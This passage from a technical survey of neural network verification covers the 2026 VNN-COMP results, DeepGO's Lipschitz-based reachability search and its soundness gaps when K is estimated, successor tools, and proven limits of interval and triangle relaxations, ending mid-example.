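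The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, can also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for the network but exclude part of the relaxed set. In the running example, a is at most 1, so ReLU(a − b) is at most 1 − b. Adding this inequality gives y ≤ b + (1 − b) = 1, the true maximum, without splitting. Finding useful cutting planes in a large network is much harder.

### The 2026 competition

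VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs all tools on rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of queries. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of queries. The main track had 24 of these sets, with 3,373 queries in total. The table shows some of this track's results.

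| Tool | Main technique | Queries solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, stars, MILP, branch and bound | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | case splitting that learns from contradictions | 2,637 | 78% |
| NNV | stars | 1,991 | 59% |
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 1,551 | 46% |
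| nnenum | stars and zonotopes | 1,378 | 41% |

Some tools have a lower share because they entered only part of the track. nnenum, for example, entered about half the sets. Vibecheck came second, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

The totals also depend on one set of 1,080 queries about small text classifiers, each with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without this set, the share of queries it solved drops from 94% to 91%, and PyRAT's share drops from 79% to 71%.

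SuperSimple gives an idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 violations to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Part of this gap has other causes, such as SuperSimple running without a GPU.

ACAS Xu is no longer a difficult test. Three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, whereas in 2017 Reluplex took hours on average to prove the clear-of-conflict property. Better hardware accounts for part of this improvement. Four tools also solved all 100 queries in a set built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, the kind of problem used to prove that verification is NP-complete.

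The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, but some allow only a single pixel to change. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it solved only 123 of 200 queries. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the 200 queries exclude any that simple linear bounds could prove.

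Another difficult query set uses image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries. Kaulen, who proposed the set, had deliberately included 18 queries that α,β-CROWN could not solve in 1,000 seconds.

The competition counts a claimed proof as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full points. No tool refuted any of these claims, but ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets, so its transformer result deserves some caution. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set designed to contain hidden counterexamples, and NeuralSAT gave 94. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term requirement for the competition.

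None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions merging neurons. CORA, which came sixth, is from the group that developed Ladner and Althoff's reduction method, but its entry relies on zonotopes and splitting. Neither Marabou nor any of the merging tools built on it took part. This doesn't show that they would have done badly, but the competition provides no evidence that merging helps on networks of this size.

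## Output ranges by global optimisation (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018)

The verifiers covered so far turn the network's weights into constraints or layer-by-layer bounds. DeepGO, the tool that Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) present in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, instead runs the network itself at chosen inputs. It bounds the output between those inputs using a limit on how fast the output can change.

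This limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function w of one input has the Lipschitz constant K if

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K · |x − y| for all x and y

For example, if w(0.5) = 3 and K = 2, then w(0.6) lies between 2.8 and 3.2. Any number larger than K is also a Lipschitz constant but gives wider bounds. For a function of several inputs, a measure of the distance between two input vectors replaces |x − y|.

DeepGO works with any layer that has a Lipschitz constant. It does not need linear constraints, so it can handle logistic, max-pooling and softmax layers as well as ReLUs. Softmax layers turn a classifier's scores into confidences that add up to 1.

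### Three questions as one problem

Ruan and colleagues combine the network f with a function o of its outputs. They then look for the smallest and largest values of w(x) = o(f(x)) over a box of inputs. The choice of o determines which question the two values answer:

- **Output range.** The function o picks out one output, such as the confidence in one label.
- **Safety.** Let j be the label that the network gives the original input. The function o is the largest lead that any other label has over j. If this lead is negative on the whole box, no allowed change alters the classification.
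- **Robustness comparison.** The difference between the largest and smallest values is the "reachability diameter". Of two networks, Ruan and colleagues call the one with the smaller diameter more robust.

If the confidences are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and j is the first label, the largest lead over j is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The published safety function also compares j with itself, which gives a lead of 0, so its maximum for a safe network is exactly 0. A search that only approximates the maximum cannot confirm this, but leaving j out of the comparison avoids the problem.

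A small diameter does not imply safety. If the confidence in the right label ranges from 40% to 60%, the diameter is 20 percentage points, but another label may have higher confidence at the lower end. A range from 70% to 100% has a larger diameter but is safe.

DeepGO finds the minimum and maximum to within a tolerance ε. The published definition requires the lower end of the reported interval to be at least the true minimum minus ε, and the upper end to be at most the true maximum plus ε. This allows intervals that are far too narrow. If the true range is [0, 1], the single point 0.5 meets both conditions. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) require each end to be within ε of the true extreme. Their tool, DeepAgn, is a successor to DeepGO.

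### The search in one dimension

Consider the minimum first, since finding the maximum of w is the same as finding the minimum of −w. Each run of the network at a point y gives a lower bound on the output everywhere else:

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K · |x − y|

The right-hand side has the shape of a tent whose peak touches the graph of w at y. After several runs, the highest tent at each x gives the best bound, and together the tents form a sawtooth curve below the graph. Between two neighbouring points p and q, the sawtooth reaches its lowest height

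z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2

at the position

x = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K)

DeepGO starts with the two ends of the interval and repeats these steps:

1. Take the lowest height of the whole sawtooth as the lower bound l on the minimum.
2. Take the smallest output seen so far as the upper bound u on the minimum.
3. If u − l is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise run the network at the position where the sawtooth is lowest, and return to step 1.

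On the interval from 0 to 1, w(x) = |x − 0.3| has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.3. With K = 2, the end values w(0) = 0.3 and w(1) = 0.7 give a sawtooth whose lowest height is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the minimum lies in [−0.5, 0.3]. The next point is 0.5 − 0.4/4 = 0.4, where w is 0.1. The lowest height is now 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 on the left of this point and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on the right, which gives the bounds [−0.2, 0.1].

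| Runs so far | Newest point | Output there | Lower bound l | Upper bound u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.1875 | 0.1125 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.3125 | 0.0125 | −0.031 | 0.0125 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the search stops after seven runs. The table shows that the lower bound can stay the same when two teeth are equally low, although Ruan and colleagues state that it rises in every round. The tie only delays the search, because the next round removes the other tooth.

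The procedure is a CEGAR loop with the sawtooth as the over-approximation. Suppose the property is w ≥ −0.1. After two runs, the sawtooth dips to −0.5 at x = 0.4, which looks like a violation. The network's real output there is 0.1, so the counterexample is spurious, and the new tent at that point removes it. After five runs, the lower bound is −0.075, which proves the property.

A proof of this kind has to use l, the bound from the sawtooth. The smallest output seen so far, u, can only refute a property. After five runs u is 0.05, but w ≥ 0.05 is false because w(0.3) = 0. DeepGO's published stopping step returns the network's output at the lowest point of the sawtooth. This output is never below the true minimum and may be above it, so it cannot safely replace l.

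### Several inputs

For a network with several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another:

min w(x₁, …, xₙ) = min over x₁ of (min over x₂ of (… min over xₙ of w(x₁, …, xₙ)))

The outermost search varies only x₁. For each value of x₁ it tries, it fixes x₁ and starts a search over x₂, which in turn starts searches over x₃, and so on. Only the innermost search runs the network. The same K works at every level because taking the minimum over the other inputs cannot make the function steeper.

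The errors at each level of the nested search add up, so two levels with a tolerance of 0.05 each can give a result that is off by 0.1. Ruan and colleagues prove that the error grows only linearly with the number of inputs, but with eight inputs, a total tolerance of 0.05 still requires a tolerance of 0.00625 at each level.

If each inner search returns its lower bound, every tent in the outer search starts at or below the true value, so the final lower bound is valid without correction. If the inner searches instead return the smallest outputs found, some tents may start too high, and the proof must then subtract the inner error from the outer lower bound.

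Ruan and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that keeps all the unfinished one-dimensional searches and always continues with the most promising one, instead of finishing each inner search before moving on. This can save many runs when large parts of the input box clearly do not contain the minimum.

### The number of runs

Flat functions are the hardest, because no part of the box looks better than the rest. Suppose w is constant on an interval of length 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.05. Between two points a distance d apart, the sawtooth dips 5d below the graph. The search can stop only when every gap is at most 0.01 wide, which takes about 100 runs. For general K and ε, it takes about K/(2ε) runs.

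Full nesting over eight inputs could therefore need 100⁸ = 10¹⁶ runs, which would take more than 300 years at a million runs per second. The adaptive version cannot help here, nor can any other method that uses only the network's outputs and K. If K limits the change in output relative to the largest change in any single input, each run rules out a deeper minimum only within a cube of side 0.01, and covering the box takes 100⁸ such cubes.

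Flat stretches are common in nested searches. In the running example, y = max(a, b), the largest output over b is 1 for every a, so DeepGO's outer search for the maximum runs over a flat function.

Ruan and colleagues say that their algorithm's performance does not depend on the size of the network. For a given K, this is true of the number of runs, which depends only on K, the tolerance and the inputs that vary. A larger network makes each run slower, but a single run takes little computation compared with solving a large system of constraints. Constraint-based methods are limited because their running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. DeepGO avoids this, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary.

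*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which Huang and Ruan wrote with six others, acknowledges that DeepGO can handle state-of-the-art networks but is restricted by the number of input dimensions that change. A robustness query in which all 784 pixels of an MNIST image may change is far beyond what DeepGO can handle.

### Where K comes from

The amount of computation and the guarantee both depend on the Lipschitz constant K. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K for the whole network. For a ReLU or tanh layer, the constant can be the norm of the weight matrix, which measures how much the matrix can enlarge a change. For a logistic layer, Ruan and colleagues use half the norm, but a quarter would be enough because the slope of the logistic curve is never more than ¼. Their formula for the softmax layer mistakenly uses the layer's inputs where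 the derivative contains its outputs.

The product of the layers' constants is usually too large. In the running example, a − b changes by at most 2 when a and b each change by at most 1, so the first layer has the constant 2. The output adds two neurons, which gives another factor of 2. The product is therefore 4, although max(a, b) then changes by at most 1. With K = 4 instead of 1, a search over a flat function needs four times as many runs for each input, and so 16 times as many for both inputs together.

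This gap can widen with every layer. If each layer has a constant of 2, the product is 64 for six layers and more than 500,000 for 19 layers. When K is computed this way, the number of runs does depend on the network's weights and depth.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that finding the smallest valid constant is NP-hard. But there are better bounds than the product. In *ReachLipBnB*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) solve a convex optimisation problem once, in advance, to bound how fast the output can change in chosen directions. They then use these bounds in a branch-and-bound search, which can reduce the error to any desired level.

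Ruan and colleagues propose a cheaper way to obtain K, which is to estimate it during the search. They take the steepest slope between neighbouring points so far and multiply it by a factor η greater than 1:

K = η · max |w(yⱼ) − w(yⱼ₋₁)| / |yⱼ − yⱼ₋₁|

For w(x) = |x − 0.3|, the ends of the interval give a slope of 0.4. With η = 2, the first estimate is 0.8, below the true constant of 1. The estimate rises after the run at the next point. A smaller K speeds up the search, but if K is below the true constant, the sawtooth may rise above the graph and the lower bound may be wrong.

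### A minimum that the search can miss

Ruan and colleagues say that estimating K does not compromise convergence. They argue that as the number of runs goes to infinity, the steepest observed slope approaches the steepest slope of w, so multiplying it by η eventually gives a valid constant. But DeepGO stops after finitely many runs, and the estimated K helps determine when.

A small ReLU network shows how this can fail:

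w(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 10|x − 0.4|), for x between 0 and 1

The output is 1 except between x = 0.3 and x = 0.5, where it falls to its minimum of 0 at x = 0.4 and rises again. DeepGO first runs the network at 0 and 1, and both outputs are 1. The observed slope is 0, so the estimated K is 0 for any η. Both bounds are then 1, so the search stops and DeepGO reports a minimum of 1. It would therefore accept the false property w ≥ 0.9 as proved.

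More starting points do not remove the problem. The output is 1 at each of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the estimate is still 0. A finer grid would find this notch but could miss a narrower one.

A valid constant prevents the error. With K = 11, the lower bound after those five runs is 1 − 11 × 0.25/2 = −0.375, so the search has to continue. One of its next points is 0.375, where the output is only 0.25.

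The convergence argument is therefore circular. The estimate becomes valid if the points eventually fill the whole interval, but they do so only if K is large enough to keep the search going. Even when the search converges, one cannot tell from the estimate when it has become large enough.

The survey describes a similar weakness in CLEVER, which also estimates Lipschitz constants from samples. It cites Ian Goodfellow's objection that such an estimate only statistically approximates a lower bound, so CLEVER has a soundness problem. The survey therefore lists CLEVER among methods with statistical guarantees, but it lists DeepGO among those with guaranteed, converging bounds. DeepGO's classification is right when K is valid, but Goodfellow's objection also applies to DeepGO when K comes from observed slopes.

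An experiment with DeepAgn, which uses the same formula for K, shows the effect on a real network. DeepAgn computes a "safe radius", the largest change to an input that leaves its classification unchanged. With K fixed at 0.1, it returned a false safe radius. With K at 1 or more, above the smallest valid constant, it found the exact radius, and larger values only increased the number of iterations.

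An estimated K is still useful for finding violations, since every output that DeepGO computes is one the network actually produces. One could also use the estimate to guide the search and a valid constant to compute the final lower bound, but that bound might be too loose to prove anything.

### The NP-completeness argument

Ruan and colleagues claim that their reachability problem is NP-complete, with complexity measured in the number of inputs that change. They show that it is NP-hard by turning a 3-SAT formula into a network, as Katz and colleagues did for ReLU queries, but they encode the variables differently. A positive input stands for true and a negative one for false. Two neurons, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), represent each variable v and its negation. For the clause "a or not b or c", another neuron computes

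ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(c)

This sum is positive exactly when at least one of the three entries is true. The network outputs the negative of each clause's sum, and o takes the largest of these outputs. The result, w, is below 0 exactly when every clause is true, so deciding whether w can go below 0 decides whether the formula has a solution.

This last step should state that the formula is satisfiable if and only if w can go below 0. The paper instead has "cannot reach 0", which is wrong because setting all inputs to 0 makes every sum 0, and therefore w, whatever the formula. The proof works with this correction.

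Sälzer and Lange criticised this reduction in the same paper in which they repaired the one by Katz and colleagues. They object that one cannot treat all negative numbers as "false", because the sign of a sum depends on the sizes of its terms. For example, 2 − 3 is negative but 2 − 1 is positive. This objection does not seem to apply here, since each clause neuron adds only numbers that are at least 0, so the sum is positive whenever any term is positive.

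The other half of the proof, which should show that the problem is in NP, has more serious gaps. Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs have to change and in what order, and then apply the one-dimensional search to these inputs, from the last to the first. If this means one search per input, it can miss the minimum. Consider

w(a, b) = 3|a − b| + a + b

on the unit square, starting from a = b = 1, where w = 2. Lowering b alone to 0.9 raises w to 2.2, and lowering a alone has the same effect. Searches over one input at a time, in either order, therefore stay at (1, 1), while the true minimum is 0, at (0, 0). The full nested search would find it, but its number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

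A proof of membership in NP requires the number of steps to be polynomial in the length of the problem's description, and even the one-dimensional search does not meet this requirement. Its number of runs grows in proportion to K/ε. Writing K = 1,000,000 takes only seven digits, but a flat function then needs a million times as many runs as with K = 1.

Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof does not close these gaps entirely, because it covers only piecewise linear activations, while DeepGO also accepts logistic and softmax layers.

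In their comparison with other tools, Ruan and colleagues list "lower computational complexity" as an advantage, because a network usually has far fewer inputs than neurons. The advantage holds only if few inputs vary. A classifier with 784 input pixels and 300 ReLUs has more inputs than neurons.

### Two-input networks against Sherlock and Reluplex

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Sherlock and Reluplex on six networks with two inputs and one output. Each input ranged from 0 to 10, and the tolerance was 0.01.

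| Hidden layers | Neurons | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 115 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 838 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 478 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 588 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO took about 5 seconds on average, which Ruan and colleagues report as a 36-fold improvement over Sherlock. This figure is the ratio of the two average times, and the last two networks account for 97% of Sherlock's total time. On the first four networks, DeepGO was only about twice as fast.

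They also report a nearly 100-fold improvement over Reluplex, based on comparing Reluplex's average on the two networks it finished with DeepGO's average on all six. On those two networks alone, DeepGO was almost 700 times as fast.

These ratios are only rough guides, because Ruan and colleagues took the times for Sherlock and Reluplex from Dutta and colleagues instead of running those tools themselves. Dutta and colleagues had used a workstation with 23 processor cores, while DeepGO ran on a laptop, so the hardware favoured Sherlock and Reluplex. The tools also probably analysed networks with different weights, because Ruan and colleagues trained their own six networks on Dutta and colleagues' data.

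These results support the claim that the number of neurons has little effect on DeepGO's running time. DeepGO took less time on the network with 1,000 neurons than on either network with 500, while Sherlock's time rose steeply on the larger network. However, the networks had only two inputs, which is close to the best case for a nested search, and DeepGO would have done less well with 20.

The paper does not report which K these experiments used, or whether K was an estimate. With K = 10, a flat function would need 5,000 runs per input, or 25 million for both inputs together. DeepGO finished the smallest network in 0.4 seconds, so either K was much smaller or the search could skip most of the box.

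Ruan and colleagues also report that, on ACAS Xu, DeepGO was about as fast as BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, and faster than the other tools they considered. They again took the times for BaB and the other tools from another paper. The ACAS Xu networks suit DeepGO better than image classifiers do because they have only five inputs.

### Eight pixels of a digit

The larger experiment used seven convolutional networks trained on MNIST images, which Ruan and colleagues had reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The networks had 5 to 19 layers and classified 95% to 99% of the test images correctly. They chose 20 images, two of each digit, and marked four "features" of eight pixels each. For each network, image and feature, the eight pixels could take any value from 0 to 1 while the rest of the image stayed fixed. This made 560 problems, each with a tolerance of 0.05.

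In one example, the shallowest network classified an image of a 0 with 99.95% confidence. DeepGO computed that changing the eight pixels of one feature could move this confidence anywhere between 74.36% and 99.98%. The other nine digits therefore share at most 25.64%, so the classification cannot change. Ruan and colleagues call the network guaranteed to be safe for this image and feature.

The guaranteed minimum confidence is below 74.36%, because the network produces that value on an image shown in the paper, and the true minimum may be lower. If the total error is at most 0.05, the confidence never falls below 69.36%, which is enough to rule out another digit. But if each of the eight nested levels has a tolerance of 0.05, the total error can reach 0.4. The confidence might then fall to 34.36%, which would not rule out another digit.

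Ruan and colleagues do not report K for this experiment or say whether 0.05 is the tolerance at each level or in total. Even with K = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05 at each level, a fully nested search over a flat function of eight inputs would need at least 11 runs per input, or more than 200 million in total.

The violations that DeepGO found do not depend on K or the tolerance. For an image of a 9, changing one feature reduced the deepest network's confidence in the right answer from almost 100% to 1.8%, and the network classified the image as an 8. On the same image and feature, another network's confidence stayed between 94.2% and 100%.

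None of the seven networks was safe on every image and feature. The sixth network was safe most often, and the first three did worse. On every network, two of the four features were easier to exploit than the other two. Ruan and colleagues conclude that well-chosen layers matter more than depth alone, but seven networks with different types of layers are too few to separate the effect of layer choice from that of depth.

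Ruan and colleagues also claim that DeepGO can handle networks with millions of neurons. The deepest networks they test have 19 layers and small inputs, and they leave scaling to ImageNet for future work.

### Recurrent networks and rotated images

DeepAgn extends the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed part of each result into the next step. For a sequence of fixed length, copying the network once per step and connecting the copies gives an ordinary feed-forward network. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues use this to prove that recurrent networks with bounded inputs also have a Lipschitz constant. The search doesn't need the connected copies, since it only has to run the original network.

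DeepAgn finds the safe radius by binary search, computing the output range at each radius it tries. The table compares DeepAgn with POPQORN, which bounds the outputs of recurrent networks with linear relaxations. The last column shows the average size of the changes an attack needed to alter the classification. All the networks classified MNIST images in four or seven steps.

| Network | POPQORN | DeepAgn | Attack |
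|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 7 steps, 64 neurons | 0.020 | 0.523 | 0.843 |
| Recurrent, 4 steps, 32 neurons | 0.018 | 0.619 | 0.842 |
| LSTM, 7 steps, 64 neurons | 0.019 | 0.402 | 0.713 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 neurons | 0.008 | 0.322 | 0.621 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network with extra components for retaining information over many steps. DeepAgn's radii are much larger, and all the averages are below those of the attack, as they should be. But DeepAgn's radius is safe only if K is valid, while POPQORN's is certainly safe. The main text also does not state how many pixels could change in this comparison, and a radius for a few pixels would be larger than one for the whole image.

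DeepAgn's running time depended little on the length of the sequence. For a recurrent network with 64 neurons, it took 254 seconds with 4 steps and 314 seconds with 56. However, the time grew exponentially with the number of changing pixels. Only seven of the 8,000 input values could change in a test on one-second sound recordings, and six pixels could change in a test on a network that reads scanned words.

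The group's method is better suited to changes with few parameters, however many pixels they affect. Wang and colleagues look for the combination of rotation, scaling and shift of an image that most reduces the margin by which a classifier favours the right label. Four numbers describe the change: the angle, the scale, and the horizontal and vertical shifts. Their tool, GeoRobust, took a few seconds per image on ResNet50, a large image classifier. They used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that those with more parameters were generally more robust.

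GeoRobust uses the DIRECT algorithm, which can search without knowing K. DIRECT divides the box of parameters into thirds, runs the network at the centre of each part, and continues with the parts that could contain the minimum for some value of K. It eventually divides every part, so it approaches the true minimum of any continuous function. In the worst case it searches a full grid, which takes 3¹² = 531,441 runs for four parameters with each parameter's range divided into thirds three times.

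A proof of robustness still requires a lower bound, and GeoRobust estimates it from the slopes between points. On the notch function above, GeoRobust would first evaluate the points 1/2, 1/6 and 5/6. The output is 1 at all three, so the estimated slope would again be 0.

### Networks in a control loop

In a control system, a network repeatedly takes the state of a machine as input and outputs an action, which changes the state. Most tools compute a set that contains all possible states after one step and use it as the starting set for the next, so over-approximation errors accumulate.

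Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, avoid this by treating the state at a given time as a function of the initial state. Their tool, DeepNNC, simulates the whole system from chosen initial states to find the smallest and largest values of each state variable. It solves a separate problem for each time, so errors in one range do not affect the next. Unlike DeepGO, it returns the lower bound from the sawtooth as its minimum.

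The search requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole simulation. Zhang, Ruan and Xu prove that one exists if the network and the machine's equations have Lipschitz constants. Over one control step of length t, their bound on how much a difference between two initial states can grow is

(1 + Lᵤ · Lₙ · t) · e^(Lₓ · t)

Here Lₙ is the network's constant, and Lᵤ and Lₓ limit how strongly the action and the current state affect the machine's rate of change. The bounds for successive steps multiply. With Lᵤ · Lₙ = 2, Lₓ = 1 and t = 0.1, the factor is 1.33 per step, so the bound exceeds a million after 50 steps. With a bound that large, even a flat function would need an enormous number of simulations. The true constant may be far smaller, especially if the controller brings different states closer together.

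DeepNNC therefore estimates a separate local constant for each part of the input range. This speeds up the search, because flat parts no longer use the constant of the steepest part. But the lower bound is valid only if no local estimate is too small.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu report that DeepNNC was on average 37 times as fast as a version of Sherlock for control systems, 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and 768 times as fast as ReachNN*. The other three tools enclose the possible states in polynomials with explicit error bounds, so they do not rely on an estimated Lipschitz constant.

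## When over-approximation cannot prove a true property

Let M be the true maximum of an output y over the allowed inputs, and U the upper bound that an over-approximation gives. The property y ≤ c is true if M ≤ c, but the over-approximation proves it only if U ≤ c. A true property therefore stays unproved exactly when c < U, which means the error U − M is larger than the margin c − M. On the running example, M is 1 and the triangle relaxation gives U = 1.5, so it cannot prove the property for 1 ≤ c < 1.5, although the property is true.

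There are three ways to close the gap. A tighter relaxation lowers U directly. A refinement divides the problem into cases and lowers U in each. The third way is to change the network, either by rewriting the same function in a form that the relaxation handles better or by retraining. All three have limits, some of which researchers have proved.

### Cutting the input near the corner

The triangle relaxation of y = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b) is loosest at a = b = 1. Take a box that touches this point, with a between 1 − d₁ and 1 and b between 1 − d₂ and 1. Then a − b lies between −d₁ and d₂, and the upper edge of the triangle gives

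y ≤ b + d₂(a − b + d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

Both a and b have positive coefficients here, so the bound is largest at a = b = 1, where it equals

1 + d₁d₂/(d₁ + d₂)

For a square box of side d, the computed upper bound on y is 1 + d/2, so a side of 0.4 is small enough to prove y ≤ 1.2.

If we cut the input square into four equal squares, only the one that touches (1, 1) has a bound above 1, namely 1.25. In the two squares off the diagonal, a − b never changes sign, so the relaxation is exact and the bound is 1. The lower left square has a bound of 0.75. Cutting the square that touches (1, 1) into four lowers the overall bound to 1.125, which proves y ≤ 1.2 with seven boxes in total. Each further round adds three boxes and halves the error, so proving y ≤ 1.01 takes 19 boxes and proving y ≤ 1.000001 takes 58.

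The property y ≤ 1 is also true, but cutting the square into finitely many boxes can't prove it. One of the boxes always has a corner at (1, 1) and sides of positive length, so its bound on y is above 1. A single split on the sign of a − b proves the property, because the split follows the diagonal line where the ReLU bends, which the edges of a box can't do.

With n inputs, halving every side of the input box produces 2ⁿ pieces, compared with four for two inputs, so this kind of refinement can be impractical even for a property that holds by a wide margin.

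### Networks that intervals analyse almost exactly

An analysis can be more precise on one network than on another that computes the same function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives an example with one input x. Both networks output 1 for x ≤ 0, 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, and 0 for x ≥ 1. For inputs in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range [0, 1] for the other. The same function can be written as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), for which interval arithmetic is exact on every input interval, because each step is monotone and so maps the endpoints of one interval to the endpoints of the next.

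Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive tolerance. Then there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis, on every box in that set, returns a range whose ends are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on that box.

The proof builds the network out of horizontal slices:

1. Cut the range of f into slices of height δ/2.
2. For each slice, build a subnetwork that outputs 0 where f is clearly below the slice and 1 where f is clearly above it. It consists of "bumps", each equal to 1 on one box of a fine grid and 0 a little way outside it, followed by a step that cuts off anything above 1.
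3. Multiply each subnetwork's output by δ/2 and add them all to the minimum of f.

The cut-off keeps every slice between 0 and 1 even in interval arithmetic. On a given box, the analysis can introduce error only in the slices next to the minimum and maximum of f. There are at most two of these at each end, and each adds at most δ/2.

This result shows only that such a network exists, not how to train it. The network can also be enormous. With only two grid points per pixel of an MNIST image, the grid has 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶.

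### Three points that defeat intervals

The tolerance δ in this theorem cannot be zero. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), using three points on a line. The network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive one at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so it is reasonable to ask for the right sign at every distance below 1 from each point. Interval analysis cannot prove this for every radius below 1, whichever feed-forward ReLU network is used.

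Getting the signs right is easy. The network

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

computes 1 − |x|, which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. But for x between −r and r, interval arithmetic lets both ReLUs reach r together, so its lower bound is 1 − 2r instead of the true 1 − r. It proves the sign around the middle point only for r below 0.5.

A different network does better:

g(x) = 1 − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 · ReLU(−x − 0.9)

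Both neurons are inactive until |x| reaches 0.9, so the analysis is exact up to that point, and the proof works for every radius below 0.95. Moving the bends closer to −1 and 1 and making the slopes steeper raises this limit towards 1, but it never reaches 1.

The general proof starts from continuity, which forces the output to be 0 at both x = −1 and x = 1 if the signs are right at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues show, by induction over the operations that make up a network, that whenever two inputs have the same output, interval analysis includes that output in its computed range for some smaller interval strictly between them. Here the shared output is 0, so the analysis cannot exclude 0 on some interval inside (−1, 1), although the true output is positive everywhere on that interval.

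The two theorems are compatible because the smallest correct output approaches 0 as the radius approaches 1, so any fixed error eventually exceeds it. For a fixed radius such as 0.99, the theorem with the tolerance guarantees that there is a network that can be proved robust with intervals.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limit is stricter. Suppose a network must output exactly 1 and −1 alternately at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on. For a radius α of at most 1, no such network has an interval proof once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is 9 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1. For the output to change direction repeatedly, the slopes of some neurons must cancel those of others, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of these slopes. If no interval proof is required, one hidden layer is enough to give the required outputs at any number of points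 on a line.

### The triangle relaxation and the maximum of two numbers

Would a better relaxation remove such limits? In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions can be represented by a ReLU network that a given relaxation analyses exactly on every input box. The table gives their results, and earlier results they cite, for continuous piecewise linear functions of one input.

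| Relaxation | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Several neurons jointly | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute value |x| is a convex function that intervals cannot handle. Every network that computes it has an interval error on some box.

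With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails on max(a, b), the function that the running example computes. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has an exact triangle analysis on every box. Their argument has four steps:

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. So there is a point on the diagonal a = b with a small neighbourhood in which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal.
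2. Move and rescale this neighbourhood until it covers the square from −1 to 1 in both inputs.
3. Since all the switching happens on one line, the layers collapse. A network with a linear part and a single term α · ReLU(a − b) computes the same function there, and its triangle analysis is at least as tight.
4. To compute the maximum, this small network has to be b + ReLU(a − b). On the unit square its triangle bound is 1.5, and the true maximum is 1.

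Rewriting the network in the running example, even with more layers and neurons, cannot make the triangle relaxation exact for this function on every box. Yet the exact maximum is trivial to find. The function never decreases when a or b increases, so its maximum on a box is its value at the upper right corner.

The words "on every box" matter. Consider

y′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(b) − ReLU(a − b))

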